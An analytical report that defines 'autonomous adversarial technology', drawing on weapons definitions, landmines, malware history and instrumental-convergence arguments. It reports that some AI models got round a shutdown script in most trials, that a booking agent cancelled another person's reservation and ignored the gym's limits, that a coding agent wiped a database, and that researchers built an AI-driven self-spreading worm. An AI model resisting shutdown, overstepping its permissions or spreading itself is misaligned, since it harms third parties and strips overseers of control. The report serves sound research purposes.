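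### Definitions that demand more

Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve definitions from states and international organisations, and several of them require much more than the American one. In 2018 China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- a payload large enough to kill
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to terminate the device once it has started
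- killing and maiming regardless of conditions and targets
- learning that expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

This is probably the closest any government has come to defining autonomous adversarial technology, but it describes a weapon that hardly any commander would want. In 2011, China's military had used a much broader definition, which covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

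The 2017 Dutch definition covers weapons that select and attack targets matching predefined criteria, after a human has decided to deploy them knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it starts. Such a weapon can still serve the commander who deployed it, because it carries out the attack he ordered even though he can no longer intervene.

The older British definition required an autonomous machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". In a 2016 statement to the Geneva talks, the British government explained that such a machine would understand what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why". A parliamentary committee later criticised the definition as out of step with those of Britain's partners, which focus on whether a human intervenes. The definition is also an odd fit for this report because the weapons it covers might be the least likely to stray.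 A machine that understood its commander's reasons would have the best chance of doing what the commander wanted.

Taddeo and Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal without another agent directly intervening. Its user deploys it to exert kinetic (physical) force against an object or a person. It can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention, and it may operate with or without human control.

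A machine's "internal state" is its configuration at a given moment, such as the values in a neural network during an operation. Its "transition rules" determine how it moves from one state to the next, and a machine that can rewrite these rules is learning. By this test, a landmine is merely automatic because it has no goal and only reacts to a trigger, such as a footstep.

### Lundgren and Wood's objections

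Lundgren and Wood accept that the broad definition the Pentagon uses has wide support, but they object that it covers things with little in common, including landmines, missile interceptors, the dogs that modern armies train for assaults, and arguably human soldiers. A chatbot that an army sets up to influence foreign civilians could qualify too, because it selects people online and "engages" them by sending messages.

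They also object to the word "can". An interceptor with a broken radar cannot select targets, so on a strict reading, a law on autonomous weapons would not apply to it while its radar was broken.

Not all of these objections apply to autonomous adversarial technology. The provisional definition excludes dogs and soldiers because it covers only artefacts. The chatbot fits awkwardly in a weapons treaty, but a definition that covers both software and hardware should include it if it works against people's interests and nobody controls it. Broken machines matter even more here than in arms control, because a weapon malfunctioning and firing on its own side is one of the more obvious ways a deployer could lose control of hardware.

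Lundgren and Wood argue that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, by contrast, is too narrow. It requires kinetic force, which excludes cyberattacks and electronic warfare, although both are central to modern fighting. It also requires a physical target, but someone who jams navigation signals across a whole region is attacking the ability to navigate and may not be aiming at any particular object.

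Defining weapons by the purpose of their deployment also gives strange results. A drone carrying missiles would not be an autonomous weapon on a flight meant only for reconnaissance, but would become one mid-flight if its commander ordered it to look for targets to strike. An autonomous car would become an autonomous weapon if an insurgent disabled its crash avoidance and sent it into the gates of a base. Lundgren and Wood would say that the car "is being used as" an autonomous weapon, so that rules for weapons do not affect rules for cars.

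Their most serious objection to any definition that requires learning during use is that any weapon meeting it would be illegal from the start. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. Article 51 prohibits weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. A machine that may reprogram itself after the Article 36 review would violate both articles.

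This charge is only partly fair. The definition as written does not make autonomous weapons unlawful, though Taddeo and Blanchard's use of it comes close. They write that an autonomous weapon "may also" be able to change its transition rules, so learning is optional, and they state that a system with fixed rules can qualify. The definition does require a weapon to change its own internal states, but this is a much weaker requirement. A traffic light on a timer changes state without anyone touching it, and engineers can still test it. However, Taddeo and Blanchard also criticise the American definition for omitting adaptation, and Lundgren and Wood note that Taddeo and Blanchard's later work on autonomous weapons assumes that the weapons learn in use.

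### Two base definitions

Lundgren and Wood instead start from a simple definition and add details as needed. Their base definition of an autonomous weapon system is a machine-based weapon system that, if properly functioning and once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes dogs, and "if properly functioning" includes an interceptor with a broken radar. A lawyer could then add "designed to be lethal", and an engineer might specify which functions are autonomous and to what degree.

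The paper presents autonomous weapons as a subcategory of autonomous systems, whose more general definition was quoted earlier, but the two definitions do not fit together perfectly. An autonomous system must be able to pursue processes that further a goal, task or mission "set by a human deployer", whereas the definition of the weapon mentions no such goal. A weapon that keeps operating after its deployer's purpose has ended could therefore be an autonomous weapon system without clearly being an autonomous system. The provisional definition leaves out the clause about a deployer's goal because that clause assumes an autonomous machine works for somebody.

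### A landmine in war and after it

Suppose an army buries pressure-triggered mines across a valley to stop an enemy advance. It maps them, posts sentries, and has engineers who can remove the mines if plans change. Twenty years later, the war is over, the map is lost, and the army no longer exists, but the mines still work.

| Condition | Laid by an army in the field | Left behind after the war |
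|---|---|---|
| It is an artefact | Met | Met |
| It selects its activity or keeps it going | Met: each mine stays armed by itself | Met, in the same way |
| The activity is against people's interests | Met for the enemy; the mines serve the army | Met for anyone who crosses the valley; the mines serve nobody |
| No human controls the activity | Not met while the army can watch the valley and act in time | Met |

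The second condition is hard to judge in both columns. A mine selects targets only in the sense that it explodes under anything heavy enough, and Taddeo and Blanchard would not call it autonomous. The provisional definition includes it because it stays ready to attack for years without anyone's help. The third condition is still unresolved, because whether harming an enemy is enough to make a machine adversarial depends on whose interests count.

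The fourth condition needs more care because no one can stop a mine from exploding once someone has stepped on it, so the army can control the harm only by acting before then. Suppose a sentry sees a group of refugees 500 metres from the nearest mine. Walking at five kilometres an hour, they will reach it in six minutes. The sentry needs one minute to recognise them as civilians and two minutes to warn them by loudspeaker, which leaves three minutes to spare. In fog, he might not see them until they are 100 metres from the mine. They would then reach it in 72 seconds, before he could finish warning them.

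So control can lapse for a night even during the war. After the war there is none, because nobody is watching and nobody knows where the mines are. Ireland's point about homing weapons applies here in an extreme form. The army may have been right, in the week it laid the mines, that anyone crossing the valley would be an enemy soldier, but that judgement is useless twenty years later.

The abandoned mines resemble the PlugX worm after its makers stopped using their server, but people regain control of them differently. Researchers could reach the infected computers by acquiring one internet address, while a clearance team has to find every mine.

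The mine has the same mechanism in both columns, so an inspector could not tell by taking it apart whether it was autonomous and adversarial. Lundgren and Wood would probably object to this, as they do to a drone that changes category in mid-flight. Their objection is sound for weapons law, because states need a stable category to review a weapon before anyone uses it. It is weaker for a definition meant to identify machines that nobody controls, because a machine can become uncontrolled when the people controlling it leave.

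While the army holds the valley, its mines can kill without an operator acting and still serve the army's purpose. The same is true of the Phalanx when it shoots down a missile. A weapon can select and attack people without human intervention and still serve its deployer, so choosing its own targets is not enough to make it an autonomous adversarial technology.

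## What makes a machine adversarial if it bears no malice?

The provisional definition requires an activity with an effect, or an aim, against people's interests. As far as anyone knows, machines feel no hostility, so "adversarial" has to mean something else when it describes one. There are four plausible readings:

- Effects: the machine harms people.
- Design: somebody built it to harm people.
- Goal: it pursues a goal whose achievement harms people.
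- Resistance: it adapts to overcome people's attempts to stop it.

Three examples help to test these readings: a bridge that collapses under traffic, a landmine left behind after a war, and an AI agent described in *AI Alignment*, a page from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The agent made gym bookings for its user. It found that the gym's software did not enforce the displayed limits, so it booked further ahead than the gym allowed. When the user asked it to move them up a waiting list, the agent cancelled another person's reservation, which nobody had told it to do.

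| Reading | Collapsing bridge | Abandoned mine | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | Adversarial | Adversarial | Adversarial |
| Design | Not adversarial | Adversarial | Not adversarial |
| Goal | Not adversarial | Not adversarial: it has no goal | Adversarial |
| Resistance | Not adversarial | Not adversarial: it reacts the same way whatever people do | Adversarial: it got round the gym's limits |

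The effects reading is too broad. The bridge is a minor problem, because it fails another part of the definition: it doesn't choose its activity or keep it going. A driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian in the rain is a harder case. The car is active, possibly nobody can stop it in time, and it kills someone, yet most people would call this an accident. The effects reading is also too narrow, because it leaves out an agent that tries to cancel a stranger's reservation and fails.

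If "adversarial" means "built to harm", it includes the mine but not the booking agent, because nobody built that agent to take other people's reservations. Security specialists usually define malware in a similar way, by its maker's intent.

The goal reading needs wider wording to cover harmful methods as well as harmful goals. Some goals conflict with other people's interests in themselves, as when getting a place in a full gym class means that someone else loses theirs. Often, however, the goal is harmless and only the method does damage. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a system that is asked to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more medical trials.

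Resistance alone is a poor test of whether a machine is adversarial. A land mine harms people but doesn't evade clearance teams, while a navigation app routes around closed roads without hurting anyone. Getting around obstacles makes a harmful machine harder to stop, so this ability is more relevant to human control than to whether the machine is adversarial.

The mine and the booking agent differ from the driverless car because harm is part of how they work. The mine is built to kill, and the booking agent cancelled the reservation to get the place its user wanted. The car's journey would have gone at least as well if the pedestrian hadn't been there. This suggests a better reading, on which a machine works against people when harming them is its function, its goal or a means to its goal. Taking something people need counts as harming them as a means. An agent that empties a village's reservoir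 to cool a data centre therefore works against the villagers, because its plan depends on taking their drinking water, even though the plan would work just as well if nobody went thirsty.

### Goals without minds

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer works from the thing's material state and the laws of nature, as when predicting that a branch will break under snow. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will do what its designer built it to do. From the intentional stance, the observer ascribes information and goals to it and predicts that it will take the most reasonable action given both.

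Dennett's main example is a chess computer. The best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict move by move, but an opponent could often predict their next move by looking for the best one.

Each stance suits one of the three objects. An engineer predicts the bridge's collapse from the load and the condition of the steel. Anyone can predict that the mine will explode when someone steps on it, if it still works. Nobody could realistically trace every calculation inside the booking agent, but an observer can predict that it will look for a way to get its user a place.

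The intentional stance does not require the system to be conscious. Dennett claims only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system can explain and predict its behaviour, and he notes that the predictions are the same whatever people call these states. Philosophers disagree about what else follows from this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the stance a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is good evidence that the system really is an agent. Defining autonomous adversarial technology doesn't require settling this question, just as playing chess against a computer doesn't.

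The definition needs some limit on what can have a goal. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, but Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition. Ascribing a goal is justified only if it unites behaviours that otherwise have little in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical explains the behaviour, and ascribing a desire for food adds nothing. If an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to various sights and smells, the only good summary is that it does what is likely to get it food. Thermostats and mines fail this test because they have one kind of trigger and one kind of response.

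The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes a similar contrast that William James drew between iron filings and Romeo. Filings separated from a magnet by a card press against the card and stay there, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or finds another way round. An investigator can therefore look for a goal by blocking a machine's path and checking whether it finds a different path to the same result.

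*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on language models writing programs in several steps. The researchers inserted the beginning of a wrong piece of code, at three levels of difficulty, and checked whether the model adapted and completed the intended step, followed the false start, or wrote code that didn't work. The models did not recover reliably, at least when they could not write out their reasoning. In some cases, doubling the influence of internal components linked to the goal was enough to return a model to the intended step. Agents that can read an error message and try again have more chances to recover, so the experiment may understate how persistent they are.

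Even good behavioural evidence leaves some doubt about a machine's goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. People know roughly what a dog wants, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" for using mental language that its findings don't support. One example is the claim, in a paper's title, that language models often "know" when they are being evaluated. The researchers had shown models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation, which is weaker evidence than the title suggests.

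The gym case supports the claim that the agent acted to get its user a place, but not the claim that it wanted the stranger to miss out.

### Why an indifferent machine may oppose people

A machine that doesn't care about people may still act against them if doing so helps it achieve its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off, breaks into other machines and takes resources without regard for anyone's safety. It does these things because they help it play chess, even though nobody programmed it to do them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarizes the argument about shutdown as "being turned off means that you play no chess".

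The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea as instrumental convergence: many different final goals are easier to achieve with the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping the same goal and acquiring resources. The argument has five premises:

1. A system pursues a goal over time and chooses actions that further it.
2. For most goals, it will do better if it keeps running and has more resources.
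3. It is capable enough to recognise this and act on it.
4. People can switch it off, change its goal or withhold resources.
5. Nothing else that it values outweighs the benefit of preventing them.

If all five are true, the system will tend to oppose people whatever its goal is. Suppose an agent scores 100 points for finishing a task and none otherwise. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it stays on, but there is a 20% chance that its operator will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90, which gives the agent an 18-point incentive to do so.

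Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the possible moves its programmers defined. That is true of an ordinary chess program, which cannot represent its off switch, but much less true of an AI agent that can browse the web and run code, since these abilities may let it reach the software that would stop it.

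The more serious objection is to the fifth premise. Thorstad points out that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help achieve the agent's goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Likewise, the agent in the calculation will leave the switch alone if it values obeying its operator at more than 18 points. Thorstad adds that arguments about existential risk need to show that an agent would pursue enough power to disempower humanity, which is much more than showing that it would pursue some power.

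In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the argument, supposing that an agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires, and having more choices later. But he finds no better than even odds that it would act to promote its own survival. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time hoarding resources first.

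Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour staying on. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, relies on counting outcomes. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, or stay on and enter one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutting down earns the most in two of them and staying on in the other four, so in this sense most reward schemes favour staying on.

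Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With four such states and two rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland two times out of three. By the same logic, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. It seems more likely that counting outcomes reveals little about what a real agent would do than that Dreamland is an easy solution to the problem, because training doesn't produce goals at random.

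Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, answers Gallow without counting goals. Being switched off too early makes an agent less likely to achieve any goal that takes time, however common such goals are. Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". He also limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction. An agent unsure what its goal should be may prefer to let people overrule it.

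Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take a middle position. They compare AI systems with states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy their competitors, and regard the argument's exact strength as an open question.

The objections are strong against predictions of catastrophe, but a definition needs only the weaker claim that indifference can lead to opposition, which experiments support to some extent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and continued answering in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

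An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad notes that nobody would have come to harm in the experiment. The results look more like persistence with an assigned task than a general drive to survive, and suggest that clear instructions can often outweigh the incentive to resist. But they show that a model can work against a shutdown even if nobody has told it to value its own survival.

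### The objection that agents don't go rogue

Some commentators object to calling any of this adversarial because they think AI agents don't "go rogue" but pursue objectives that people failed to limit properly. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* describes the real danger as "AI doing exactly what we ask, at scale and without mercy". It gives the example of military simulations suggesting that drones may disable communication links that obstruct a mission. Sysdig's founder similarly remarked that agents fill in the blanks people leave for them.

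This may well be the right explanation for the gym case, since the user asked to move up the list and said nothing about other people's reservations. But it doesn't make the agent's act any less adverse to the person who lost a place.

The explanation is more useful for choosing a remedy. The operator can tighten an objective that was too loose, but a system that deliberately conceals other goals would require a different response. Even so, CSIRO doubts that extra rules are enough, because nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find.

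Machines also don't always do exactly what we ask. The coding agent that wiped a production database had explicit instructions to change nothing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that AI agents may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so the wording of a request doesn't fully determine what the agent will do.

### Whose interests count

A missile interceptor thwarts the people who fired the missile and protects the people the missile was aimed at. Whether it works "against human interests" depends on whose interests count.

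If working against the target's interests is enough to make a machine adversarial, the interceptor qualifies, and so does every burglar alarm. If only the operator's interests count, the booking agent does not qualify, because it acted in its user's favour. An AI company might like that standard because it would exclude any harm to outsiders that benefited its customers. Counting only the interests of humanity as a whole would exclude almost everything short of a global disaster.

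Third parties need the most careful treatment. The definition must cover people like the one who lost the gym reservation, who had no dealings with the agent or its user. But if it counted every loss to a third party, a price-comparison website would be working against every expensive shop. The cases differ because the gym had promised the person a place, whereas shops have no right to their customers. The relevant interests are therefore those that other people are normally expected to respect, such as life, health, property, privacy and existing agreements. People will disagree about exactly what belongs on this list, as they already do in law and ordinary life.

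War is a harder case because both sides usually believe they are entitled to win. A definition can avoid judging between them if it depends on whether a person is directing the opposition. A warship's crew decides to defend the ship and can switch off the interceptor, so the crew is opposing the attackers and the interceptor is the crew's equipment. If the crew abandoned ship with the interceptor still running and it fired on a rescue helicopter, the interceptor would be opposing people on nobody's behalf.

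People may also have an interest in keeping control for its own sake. Clark argues that a system with a sincere and correctly specified goal of human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but could still have a reason to prevent anyone from ever overriding it. It could do this by influencing the few people able to stop it, without harming anyone's health or comfort. Anyone who values self-government would still count that as working against people's interests.

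### Rogue AI and killer AI

Two definitions from 2023 describe harmful AI without mentioning malice. Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". *On Defining “Killer AI”*, a Mercatus Center brief by Summers and Coronado, defines a killer AI as a system using AI techniques that, "either by design or by circumstance, directly lead to physical harm or death".

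Bengio's definition requires autonomy and the possibility of catastrophe, but not actual harm. It covers an AI built to destroy humanity as well as one that reaches a harmful subgoal by itself. For instance, a system asked to fix climate change might design a deadly virus because humans are the main obstacle. He argues that an autonomous, goal-directed and superintelligent AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included human well-being. He answers the objection that "could" does not mean "will" by saying that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough, and that its greater power could amplify a slight misalignment.

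Summers and Coronado's definition requires physical harm but not autonomy, and one death or injury is enough. They include the phrase "by circumstance" because self-driving cars, though designed to carry people safely, have killed passengers and pedestrians. The phrase also covers using such a car to deliver a bomb. Their definition therefore includes accidents and misuse as well as machines that nobody controls.

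Most of the brief concerns the word "directly", which is difficult to apply to software that cannot act physically. Its test is the number of separate human actions, or "reactions", needed between the system's output and the harm. The system is directly responsible if that number is below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the harm. In one experiment, a researcher repurposed a drug-discovery system and it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. To carry out an attack, someone would still have to make a chemical and release it, which counts as two reactions. Two might be enough to clear a system of direct responsibility for a minor injury but not for a massacre. This is a sensible way to decide how much care a developer owes but a strange account of causation, because the same chain of events becomes more direct as the death toll rises.

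Neither definition fits the booking agent, or the Medicare break-in of June 2026, in which nobody was physically hurt. Bengio's would exclude most harmful machines because of its scale. The Mercatus definition's scale is more suitable, and it usefully covers both design and circumstance. But it excludes harm to property or privacy, and it treats the driverless car's accident like an attack.

### Harm with no single adversary

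Sometimes many systems cause harm together even though none is working against anyone. Brookings gives the example of a sudden market crash that high-frequency trading programs triggered while each pursued speed and profit.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a much larger hypothetical example, the "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. Over time the automated companies trade mainly with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow. They supply people with cheap goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

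Competitive pressure keeps this process going. If one company slows down to protect people, another takes its place, much as a group walking to a restaurant continues when one member wanders off. The web as a whole might therefore appear to have a goal, if the test is persistence when blocked. But the essay avoids treating such processes as agents, on the grounds that doing so would probably cause more confusion than it is worth.

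A group of machines can still be one adversarial technology if its parts work together, as the copies of a worm do when they take commands from the same server. The production web is different because markets, laws and human customers also keep it going, so it isn't simply an artefact. Individual machines within it may qualify as adversarial technology, such as one that drains a town's water supply while nobody can stop it. But switching off that machine would not end the process, because a competitor would take over its work. The essay proposes reducing the competitive pressure as a remedy.

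## How does it differ from ordinary malware?

Security specialists call worms and most other harmful software "malware." The official definition of malware depends on what somebody intended, so it is a poor basis for defining autonomous adversarial technology, even with an added clause about the lack of human control.

### Definitions of malware

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions of malware from official documents. One common definition covers software or firmware (the built-in software of a device) "intended to perform an unauthorized process that will have adverse impact" on a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Another covers a program that someone inserts into a system "with the intent of compromising" any of these properties. A stricter definition covers only software "designed and operated by an adversary".

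Read literally, the strict version stopped applying to PlugX when its makers abandoned their server, because nobody was operating the worm any more. Most of the other versions still apply, because they depend on why people wrote or deployed the software, which later events can't change. The provisional definition of autonomous adversarial technology depends instead on who can direct or stop the machine now.

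The two categories therefore only partly overlap. Spyware that a person operates every day is malware but not autonomous adversarial technology. The system behind the Medicare break-in is the reverse case, because it carried out an unauthorised process that OpenAI did not build it to perform.

The word "intended" is also ambiguous about whose intention counts. Suppose an AI agent with a harmless task writes a worm and releases it. If only human intentions count, the agent's program is not malware, although an identical program written by a criminal would be.

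### Worms without an operator

In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford describes worms that researchers at Xerox PARC built in the late 1970s to do useful work across a network. A worm need not be harmful, but by definition it runs without a person's help.

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment in his criminal appeal, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. Morris gave the worm four ways to break into a machine and a rule for when to copy itself. The worm first checked whether a machine already had a copy, because several copies would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. A programmer could have kept the worm out by making a clean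 machine answer "yes" to this check, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes".

Morris had underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. Suppose a machine reports that it is already infected 70 times a day, and the worm copies itself anyway one time in seven. The machine gains ten more copies a day, or 70 in a week, and each copy starts checking other machines. Morris had designed the worm to die when someone shut a computer down, but that usually happened only once every week or two.

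By Spafford's account, the worm affected perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 machines. Morris soon noticed that it was spreading much faster than he had expected. He and a friend quickly sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

Other people stopped the worm. Within 12 hours of its discovery, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt it, and by the following evening had published fixes for all the flaws it used. Some sites had disconnected from the internet as a quarantine, which also slowed the spread of the fixes.

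The court upheld Morris's conviction because the law required him to intend only the unauthorised access, not the damage. Definitions of malware also differ over what must be intended. His worm clearly fits the wording about an unauthorised process, but it fits the wording about an intent to compromise a system less well, because he had tried to keep it from interfering with normal use.

WannaCry was ransomware that spread on 12 May 2017. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to restore them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. England's National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target, but the attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled as a result.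 Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had the same vulnerability, which the service's technology body had warned about in March and April.

A security researcher stopped the WannaCry outbreak without at first realising it. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, MalwareTech (2017) describes running a copy of WannaCry in a test environment and noticing that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track the infection. WannaCry continued only if it couldn't reach the address, so new copies then shut down before encrypting anything. An employee at first told him, wrongly, that registering the address had triggered the encryption. He checked by blocking the address on his test machine, and the ransomware ran.

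It is unclear why WannaCry's makers included this check. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) describes two theories: that the check was a deliberate kill switch in case the spread got out of control, or that it was a trick to avoid analysis. Many test environments answer every request, even for addresses that don't exist, so an answer would suggest that WannaCry was running in one. MalwareTech favours the second theory and considers the trick badly thought out.

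Whether anyone controlled WannaCry that morning depends on what the check was for. If it was a kill switch, the makers could have stopped the outbreak at any time and chose not to. If it was a botched trick, they may not have realised that registering one domain would stop every copy, in which case the check gave them no control.

Registering the address stopped only that version of the worm. Three days later, Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version with a different address, which the security company's researchers also registered.

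Both worms picked their victims without human intervention, and the first did so nearly four decades ago. Running without a person's help therefore cannot distinguish a new kind of malware from ordinary malware.

### Fixed and generated attack logic

Morris chose the four ways his worm could break into a machine before he released it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "encoded logic", meaning that the worm's author works out the attack in advance and the worm repeats it on every machine. A worm with "generated logic" instead uses an AI model to examine each machine, devise an attack for it and revise the attack if it fails.

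The difference is whether the attack logic is encoded in advance or generated by the technology itself, not how many methods it has. A worm with a thousand ready-made attacks still has encoded logic, so defenders can stop it by repairing every flaw on a fixed list. Against generated logic, each repair closes only one route, so defenders cannot finish the job this way.

The distinction also affects whether a worm passes Bennett's test for having a goal. WannaCry does much the same thing on every machine, so a description of its mechanism explains everything it does. If a worm gets into many machines by unrelated methods, the best summary of its behavior is that it does whatever is likely to spread it. Morris's worm is in between, but his own list of four methods describes it well enough.

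The idea of autonomous malware predates the technology. In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, Théron and Kott (2019) predicted malicious agents that would identify their own targets inside military systems and devise attacks to suit what they found. They expected human defenders to be too slow for such attacks and proposed defensive agents to fight the malicious ones.

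### An experiment with an AI-driven worm

Guan and colleagues built a worm with generated logic and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones. The network imitated a company's, with Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices such as cameras. Every machine had at least one known type of weakness, such as outdated software or a bad configuration.

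The worm started on one machine, with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses. It used an open-weight language model from 2025, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The model fits on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. No one helped the worm after launch.

To spread, the worm had to identify a machine's weakness, gain administrator control and start a working copy of itself there. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. Because the worm can alter its own code, they inspected the machines directly as well as checking its logs. The table gives the averages.

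| Stage | Machines per run | Share of previous stage | Share of all 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness identified | 31.3 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Administrator control gained | 23.1 | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Copy running | 20.4 | 88.3% | 61.8% |

The paper describes 73.8 per cent as the share of the network that the worm exploited, but the worm exploited 23.1 out of 33 machines, which is 70 per cent. The worm took over 73.8 per cent of the machines with an identified weakness. The 61.8 per cent for copies is a share of the whole network. The chain of copies reached about five generations on average and seven at most.

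The worm gained administrator control in only 44 per cent of individual attempts. Most failures occurred because the model had picked a suitable approach but written faulty code. Different copies of the worm made up for this by retrying the same machine. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 1 − 0.56³ = 82 per cent of the time. The worm took over less than 82 per cent of the machines, even with a week for retries, which suggests that some machines were much harder for it than others.

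Three of the machines had flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm did not discover these flaws, but it could consult published information about them while it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use new information this way doesn't need its author to update it each time somebody publishes a flaw.

The model chose what to do on each machine, within an order of steps that people had fixed. The researchers wrote a program around the model that divided each attack into eight phases, checked that the worm had completed each phase before starting the next, and made it abandon plans that kept failing. The program also supplied relevant guidance and ready-made tools for copying. Guan and colleagues argue that such support matters more than the model's raw ability.

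The paper claims that the worm can sustain itself on stolen computing power. In the design, a copy on a machine with a suitable graphics processor installs the language model there, and copies on weaker machines send prompts to that model. Because the model runs on stolen machines, no company could cut off the worm's access to AI.

The 15 main runs did not test this, because the researchers had too few processors. The worm relied on a shared pool of 30 processors outside the simulated network. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to machines with their own processors, and it installed the model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part of the design worked, but no run combined them from beginning to end. The researchers acknowledge that the main runs may overstate how fast the worm would be if it had to start with a single suitable machine.

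### From the laboratory to real networks

The simulated network was an easy target because every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, with no antivirus software or active firewall. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, calls the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He adds that even basic monitoring could flag some of its activity.

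The researchers gave the worm no means of hiding and no instructions to cover its tracks, to avoid helping criminals. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how a stealthy version would fare against an alert defender. The results could also overstate the worm's success on an ordinary company network, where most machines have no obvious weakness, or understate the success of a worm with a better model.

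The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. WannaCry, by contrast, became a major incident for the NHS within a day. A slower worm gives people more time to notice and respond, but Guan and colleagues expect that extra time to shrink as models and chips improve. The worm could also take longer to stop, because surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines.

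Guan and colleagues state that their worm has never run outside the laboratory. According to Live Science, it was still unclear in June 2026 whether attackers would adopt similar techniques. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), which reviews evidence up to August, also treats the worm as a laboratory result. The 2025 spying campaign did reach real networks, but people were directing it.

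### Means and purpose

A system has autonomy of means if it works out for itself how to achieve a goal. It has autonomy of purpose if it also sets or changes the goal. The AI-driven worm has considerable autonomy of means but no autonomy of purpose. The researchers told it to take over as many machines as it could, and it pursued that goal throughout.

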